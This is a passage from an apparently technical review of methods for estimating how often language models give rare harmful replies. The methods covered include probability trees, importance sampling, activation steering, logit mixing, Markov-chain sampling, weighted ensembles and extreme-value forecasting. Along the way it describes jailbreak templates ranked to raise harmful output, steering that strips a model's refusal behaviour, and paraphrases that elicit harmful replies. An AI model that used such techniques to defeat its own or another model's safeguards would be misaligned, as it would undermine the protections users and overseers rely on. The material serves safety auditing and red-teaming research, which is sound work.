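The models looked equally safe under greedy decoding, but the trees suggested that Mistral would often give a harmful reply. Prompts whose trees had more probability on harmful replies also tended to produce harmful samples more often. Picking the template with the highest score for each request gave 2.6 to 7.4 times as many harmful samples as picking one at random.

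This is good evidence that red teams can use the score to choose which prompts to try first. It is weaker evidence that the scores are accurate, because a rank correlation compares only their order. If every score were ten times too low, the correlation would be the same. The samples also came from jailbreak prompts, so they don't confirm the figure of 0.211 for plain requests.

### Testing the guarantee

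If every prefix keeps at least a share α of its next-token probability, a tree of L tokens keeps at least α^L of the total. The guaranteed share falls quickly with length:

| Tokens | α = 0.99 | α = 0.999 | α = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.61 | 0.95 |

A larger α slows the decline but lets more tokens in at every prefix, so the tree grows faster.

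The guarantee also requires that the cap k never takes effect before the tokens' total probability reaches α. Kapoor and colleagues state this condition, but they used α = 0.99, L = 8 and k = 2, so two tokens would have to hold 99% of the probability at every prefix. (The paper gives these values for its later experiments and describes them as unchanged.) Gross and colleagues found that Gemma models needed three tokens to pass 90% on average, and that a Llama model needed more. Their prompts were ordinary, and the start of a refusal is more predictable, but the cap must have taken effect at many prefixes.

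How the models compare depends on how much probability the search left unexplored. If the guarantee held, that would be at most 8%. Llama's harmful probability would then lie between 0.2% and about 8%, and Mistral's would be at least 21.1%, so Mistral would be provably worse by this measure, but Llama could not be ranked against the Qwen models. If the two retained tokens instead held 95% of the probability at each prefix, the tree would keep only 66% of the total, and Llama's upper bound would rise to about 34%. Below a retained share of about 97% per token, the ranking of Llama and Mistral can no longer be proved.

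An auditor can add up the probabilities of all the retained branches to find the share that the tree kept, rather than relying on α^L. Kapoor and colleagues report the harmful part of that sum but not the total. With both numbers, a reader could calculate the upper bound for each model.

### Judging the first eight tokens

Eight tokens are enough for "Sure, here is how you can do" but not for the instructions, so a judge who labels such an opening harmful is predicting the rest of the reply. If half of the openings labelled harmful led to harmless text, Mistral's 21.1% would correspond to about 10.6% of complete replies. Harmful text can also follow an opening that looks safe. Neither bound on the openings therefore applies to complete outputs.

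Such predictions should be fairly good, because earlier work cited by Kapoor and colleagues found that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. A model that has begun to comply will therefore often continue. But their search experiments, which used the tree's score to guide an automated attack that tries many prompts against a model, show the limits of these predictions. On a small DeepSeek reasoning model, 73.3% of runs found at least one successful prompt, but the success rate fell to 31.7% when the score was also used to choose which prompt to return. The other three models in that experiment showed large drops too. The drop may have been largest on the DeepSeek model because its first eight tokens are part of its reasoning, not its answer.

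Some behaviours can't be undone by later tokens. For example, if the behaviour is using a slur anywhere in the reply, a reply that does so in its first eight tokens counts however it continues. The probability found within eight tokens is therefore a valid lower bound for outputs of any length. The upper bound doesn't hold for longer outputs, because a reply that starts without a slur can still contain one later.

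A tree with two branches per token and eight steps has at most 256 openings. Building it takes at most 255 runs of the model, about as many as generating five 50-token replies, but the judge may have to read all 256 openings. For the same number of verdicts, an auditor could sample 256 complete replies. If the true rate were 21%, the estimate would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, and the judge could check each reply for actual harm instead of predicting it from the opening. For much rarer behaviours, 256 samples would probably find nothing, but the tree could still point to a dangerous opening.

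### Long outputs and tool use

Longer trees soon become impractical, since even two branches per token give about 10^30 outputs at 100 tokens. The share of total probability that the tree is guaranteed to retain also shrinks as the outputs get longer.

The lower bound also gets weaker as outputs get longer. Finding a million harmful outputs as unlikely as the earlier 200-token example, at about 7 in 10 billion each, would prove only that the behaviour has a probability of at least 0.07%. Memorised text avoids this problem only if the model is almost certain of each token. A 50-token passage is barely extractable at an average of 87% per token, and a 500-token passage at the same average would have a probability of 10^−30. At 99% per token, the 500-token passage would still have a probability of about 0.7%.

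Tools add a different difficulty. When a model searches the web or runs a program in the middle of a reply, the result becomes part of the text that it continues from, but the model doesn't choose that result. The probability of the whole exchange is then

P(exchange) = (product of the model's token probabilities) × (product of the probabilities of the tool results)

A calculator always returns the same answer, so it multiplies a path's probability by one. A web search can return different pages tomorrow, and the auditor usually has no probabilities for them. The auditor can fix the results in advance, which gives bounds that are valid only for that simulated environment, or stop at each tool call and count everything after it as unexplored. With the second approach, if 30% of the model's probability leads to a tool call, the upper bound can't fall below 30%, however thoroughly the tree search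 covers the rest.

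## Estimating rare behaviour by weighted sampling, for one prompt and across prompts

For long outputs, the bounds from a searched tree are usually too far apart to show how often a behaviour occurs. Random sampling can give an estimate, but plain sampling needs 1/P draws on average to find one example of a behaviour with probability P. Weighted sampling produces rare outputs more often than the model would, then corrects the estimate for this oversampling.

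### What repeated sampling finds

Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 outputs at a temperature of 1 for each of 313 harmful requests, none of which used a jailbreak. The table gives the share of requests for which the judge flagged at least one output as harmful:

| Model | One greedy output | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
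| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request.

Some of these flags may be false alarms, because the judge was StrongREJECT, and human raters rejected most of its flags in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. But if the false-alarm rate were the same for every request and model, the result for Olmo implies it would be at most about 2 in 100,000, which would account for flags on only 18% of requests for Llama 3.1 8B. False alarms could explain the rest only if they were much more common on Llama's outputs than on Olmo's.

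These percentages don't show how likely each harmful reply was. A request counts once whether it led to one harmful output or 5,000. Even 10,000 samples leave a lot of uncertainty about the rate. Ten harmful outputs suggest a rate of 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. (The paper gives the upper end as 0.018%, which is below the estimate itself.)

### Importance sampling

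Importance sampling draws outputs from a second model, called the proposal, that shows the behaviour more often than the target model does. Each harmful output then counts according to how likely it is under the target compared with the proposal. If p is an output's probability under the target, q is its probability under the proposal, and h is the judge's verdict (1 or 0), then

P(behaviour) = Σ p × h = Σ q × (p / q) × h

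where both sums cover all possible outputs. The second sum is the average value of (p / q) × h over outputs drawn from the proposal. An auditor can therefore estimate it from n samples:

estimate = (1 / n) × the sum, over the sampled outputs, of (p / q) × h

The weighted estimate is unbiased if the proposal can produce every harmful output that the target can. LogitTilt and output scouting do not apply this weighting to their success rates.

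Suppose that a model tells users to ignore a court summons once in 10,000 replies, always in replies that open with "Yes". A proposal distribution produces these harmful replies half the time and keeps their probabilities relative to each other the same as under the target model. Each harmful sample then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. Of 500 samples, about 250 are harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 0.01%, which matches the true rate. The standard error is about 4.5% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about five million outputs to be that precise.

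Now suppose that the target also gives a second kind of harmful reply, which opens with "No" and later says that nothing happens to people who ignore a summons. The proposal rarely writes these:

| Kind of reply | Probability under the target | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, opens with "Yes" | 0.01% | 50% | 0.0002 |
| Harmful, opens with "No" | 0.03% | 0.01% | 3 |
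| Harmless | 99.96% | 49.99% | Not counted |

The true behaviour probability is 0.04%. In about 95% of runs, the 500 samples include no harmful reply that opens with "No", and the estimate is close to 0.01%, a quarter of the true value. Most of the remaining runs include one such reply, which adds 3/500 and raises the estimate to about 0.61%, roughly 15 times the true value. These errors average out over many runs, so the method is unbiased. But an auditor who repeated the experiment a few times would probably get nearly the same low answer each time and have no reason to doubt it.

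The ideal proposal would produce only harmful outputs, in the same proportions as the target. Every weight would then equal the behaviour probability, so one sample would give it exactly. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing which outputs are harmful and how likely they are.

### Building an unsafe proposal

Angell and colleagues create their proposals with activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. For harmful requests, they take the difference between the model's average activity on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones. This gives a direction associated with refusing, and partly removing it makes the model refuse less often. The method requires no training but does require access to the model's internals.

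A stronger change yields more harmful outputs but also makes the weights more uneven. An output's weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound. If the target gives each token in a 200-token output a probability 5% higher than the proposal does, the output's weight is about 17,000, and a few such outputs can determine the whole estimate.

Two further settings keep the proposal close to the target. The first mixes the steered model's next-token probabilities with the target's, which also ensures that the proposal can produce anything the target can. In the second, the steered model writes only the opening and the target finishes the reply. The later tokens then have the same probabilities under the proposal and the target, so these cancel and the weight depends only on the opening. This is a weighted version of branching on the first few tokens.

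To choose the settings, Angell and colleagues generate trial outputs with many random combinations. They then pick the combination that gives the highest weighted average log-probability to the harmful outputs found. They do this on 10% of the requests and use the chosen combination for all of them. The procedure favours proposals that cover the kinds of harm found in the trial outputs, but it can't account for any others.

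With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues report that weighted sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The saving is far smaller than in the example above because real weights vary from one output to the next. It also excludes the computation needed to find each sample's probability under both models.

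They also tested the method on ordinary but leading questions, 20 for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and 20 for made-up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two behaviours.

The main comparison leaves out every request for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful output, so it supports the method at rates down to about one in 10,000, but not much lower. For one request to Phi-4, the method estimated a rate of 5 in a trillion. That estimate could be right, or the proposal could have missed the way Phi-4 usually produces harmful output.

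Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason first. They also give a formula for reasoning models, in which the weight covers both the reasoning and the answer. This formula may be hard to use in practice, because small differences could accumulate over the thousands of tokens in a long chain of reasoning.

### Mixing logits and extrapolating

An auditor who has a less safe variant of a model can also estimate the rate of harmful replies without weighting the samples. At each token, the software averages the two models' logits, with a chosen share of the average coming from the original model. The auditor measures the rate at several shares where harmful replies are common enough to observe, then extends the trend to 100%, which is the original model alone.

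Suppose 10% of replies are harmful when the original model's share is 70%, 1% at 80%, and 0.1% at 90%. Each step reduces the rate tenfold, so the forecast for the original model alone, at 100%, is 0.01%. On Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, the logarithm of the rate fell roughly in a straight line as the original's share rose. The method could separate requests that produced a harmful reply at least once in 100,000 samples from those that never did, using up to 30 times fewer outputs than plain sampling.

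That test measures how well the method ranks requests, which is easier than getting each rate right. No theory guarantees a straight line either. The method can also miss the same replies that importance sampling misses. If the harmful replies that open with "No" stay at 0.03% however the two models are mixed, they are hard to notice next to rates of 0.1% to 10%. The trend would still give an estimate of 0.01%, although the true total is 0.04%.

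### Markov chains from statistical physics

Physicists and chemists have long had to simulate rare events, such as a molecule changing shape. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt one of their methods, transition path sampling. It needs no unsafe variant, but it does need a numerical score for each output. The aim is to sample outputs in proportion to

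p(output) × e^(−λ × score)

where λ sets the direction and strength of the bias. If λ is −0.1, an output that scores ten points higher than another gains a factor of about 2.7. Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, so the method gets there through many small changes to one output:

1. Cut the current output at a random position and let the model write a new ending.
2. Score the new version.
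3. Accept it if the bias favours the change. Otherwise, accept it with probability e^(−λ × (new score − old score)), and keep the old version if it is rejected.

In an example by Dorman and colleagues, the score measures how difficult a text is to read. "The sky is blue, radiant and dazzling" scores 2.26, and a proposed change of the ending to "radiant and cloudy" would lower the score to 0.91. With λ at −0.1, the chance of accepting this simpler version is 87%. Over a long run, accepting or rejecting proposals in this way moves the chain towards difficult text without excluding anything the model could write.

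The main experiment used TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, to continue the same opening about a rhinoceros for 100 tokens. Dorman and colleagues increased the bias in ten stages in each direction and discarded samples from stages where the chains had not settled. They combined the rest with 200,000 plain samples and used a standard technique from chemistry to recover the unbiased frequencies. For comparison, they drew about 4 million plain samples, which required generating roughly the same number of tokens.

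According to the lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 8 million generations were enough to study output properties that occur about once in a hundred trillion samples. Plain sampling would need about 12 million times as many outputs to expect a single example, so nobody can use it to check that frequency. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of their chains, some estimates for the rarest outputs changed by almost 100%. They conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

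What the chains found is also a warning about scores. The readability score was

4.71 × characters per word + 0.5 × words per sentence − 21.43

Many of the highest-scoring outputs were loops, such as a name followed by dozens of repetitions of "ru", rather than difficult prose. The formula counts such a string as one very long word. The model gave some of these outputs a high probability, so they were real failures, but not the kind the score was meant to find. A judge's mistakes could also steer a chain towards the wrong outputs, as they can in a guided search.

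A yes-or-no judge gives the chain very little guidance. If one output in a million is harmful, almost every new version gets the same verdict as the old one, so the chain accepts it and explores much as plain sampling would. Dorman and colleagues acknowledge that rare yes-or-no properties need a smoother substitute, such as a reward model's score. An auditor would have to find a score that rises as a reply gets closer to the behaviour. But the basic method needs only text from the model, provided that the interface can continue from a chosen prefix.

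### Moving samples to promising prefixes

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (October 2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues proposed a method that samples only from the original model and needs no trained proposal. The method pauses at intervals and gives more of the sampling budget to prefixes that look more likely to reach the behaviour. They report more efficient and more reliable estimates than plain sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and large models.

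A weighted ensemble tracks what share of the probability each prefix represents. Suppose 100 sampled prefixes each start with a weight of 0.01. If one looks promising, the algorithm can replace it with ten copies of weight 0.001 and let the model continue each one separately. To keep the total at 100, it merges groups of unpromising prefixes. In each group, one randomly chosen prefix survives and takes on the group's whole weight. The final estimate is the total weight of the harmful outputs, so if three of the ten copies turn out harmful and nothing else does, the estimate is 0.3%.

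Copying and merging do not change the average result, so poor guesses about which prefixes are promising make the estimate noisier but not biased. This is an advantage over a judge-scored beam search, which discards what it doesn't select. But like that search, the algorithm can select only from what the model has already produced. If every harmful reply needs an opening with a probability of one in 10,000, about 99% of runs that start with 100 prefixes give an estimate of zero. The method should work best when a reply becomes harmful in several fairly likely steps.

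### How much the wording of a prompt matters

All these methods estimate the behaviour probability for a fixed prompt. The risk from a model in use is an average over the prompts that people send:

overall risk = the sum, over all prompts, of P(prompt) × P(behaviour | prompt)

Angell and colleagues measured how much the second factor changes when only the wording does. They had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. (It had refused to rewrite four others, on biosecurity.) They then estimated the probability of a harmful reply to each version. For a request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they found:

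| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.00009% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00001% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.02% | 45% |

For Phi-4 and Qwen, the worst version was a question about how such beliefs could be "most potently spread". A user could write that without trying to get past the model's refusals.

The table compares the highest of 25 estimates with a very low one, which may be unreliable, but plain sampling confirms the effect. Across 100 requests, sampling the original wording of each 100 times gave at least one harmful output for 11% of requests with Llama, 5% with Phi-4 and 17% with Qwen. With the rewrite that had the highest estimate, the figures were 61%, 31% and 64%.

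An audit that tests only one wording can therefore give a precise but misleading estimate, because no amount of searching or sampling under that wording would reveal the risk from other wordings. If users were equally likely to send any of the 26 versions of the xenophobia request, and Phi-4 answered all but the worst one safely, the average risk would be about 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times the estimate for the original wording.

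### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

An auditor can't test every wording, but the riskiest of the tested queries may indicate how much worse the untested ones could be. Jones and colleagues base their forecasts on the ten queries with the highest behaviour probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that this upper end often has a simple shape. In their version, the score

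−log(−log p)

of the riskiest query, where p is its behaviour probability, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the top ten and extend it.

In practice, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same proportion. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10^−8 and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10^−6, so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. The forecast is then 10^−4.5, or about one in 32,000, for 10,000 queries and about one in 2,400 for 100,000 queries.

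Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the queries.

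Most of these tests used a single fixed sentence of instructions for each substance. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 outputs per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, 500 samples can't measure rates far below one in 500, so this test provides little evidence about very rare behaviour.

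They suggest importance sampling as a cheaper way to get the probabilities. Angell and colleagues took a step in this direction with their 7,725 paraphrases. They used 30% of them to predict the risk in the rest. If F is the share of tested queries with a behaviour probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is

1 − F^n

For example, if 1% of tested queries exceed a threshold, 100 new ones have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. The predictions matched the held-out queries well, but the test was fairly easy because the split was random, so almost every original request probably had paraphrases in both parts. This formula also gives no chance of exceeding the highest value already seen, whereas the straight line of Jones and colleagues can extend beyond it.

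Both approaches assume that future queries resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when future queries differ, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. Their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, far short of the scale of real use.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) uses the same forecasting method to fine-tune models so that their most serious failures are easier to forecast. This would make forecasts more trustworthy, but it would not necessarily make the failures rarer.

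### When the randomness is in the input

The other extreme is a model that always gives the same answer to the same input, so only the inputs are random. Wu and Hilton (2025) studied this case in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random strings of tokens to models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often a chosen token would be the most likely next one. The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4.3 billion samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

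An alternative to importance sampling never has to find an input that triggers the rare token. It records the model's last internal vector for each of 65,000 inputs, splits every vector into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs to make about 4.3 billion artificial vectors. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token, and it is accurate only if the two parts vary independently. In tests, both methods beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

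The recombining method may still be valuable where examples are impossible to find. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's account of the same work, describes a hypothetical model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody could find an input that produces a particular hash, so importance sampling would estimate that hash's probability as zero. Treating the hash as random makes the probability easy to estimate.

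A later study, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), ranks the methods differently. Parulekar and Liu point out that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real auditor doesn't know. Parulekar and Liu instead use a measure that stays finite at zero and is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a method can't improve its expected score by reporting something other than its best estimate. Their measure also has a setting for how much more to penalise underestimating a risk than overestimating it.

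Parulekar and Liu also introduce a method based on multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of cases pass the first threshold, a tenth of those pass the second, and so on for six thresholds, the event has a probability of one in a million. At each threshold, the algorithm discards the cases below it, copies the others and varies the copies slightly. They apply this to the model's internal vectors and score each one by how close the rare token comes to being the top choice.

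When underestimates and overestimates were penalised about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the recombining method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the recombining method did better because its estimates tended to be too high. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures might accept overestimates, but one deciding which of many alarms to investigate might not.

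These results are still far from a safety audit, because the tests used random strings instead of realistic prompts and estimated the probability of a single token instead of a harmful reply. As ARC notes, a developer who feared one particular token could block it. Splitting also varies vectors instead of text, so it may count vectors that no real input could produce. The reference values are uncertain too. At a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion samples contain only about four cases, which gives a standard error of nearly half the estimate.
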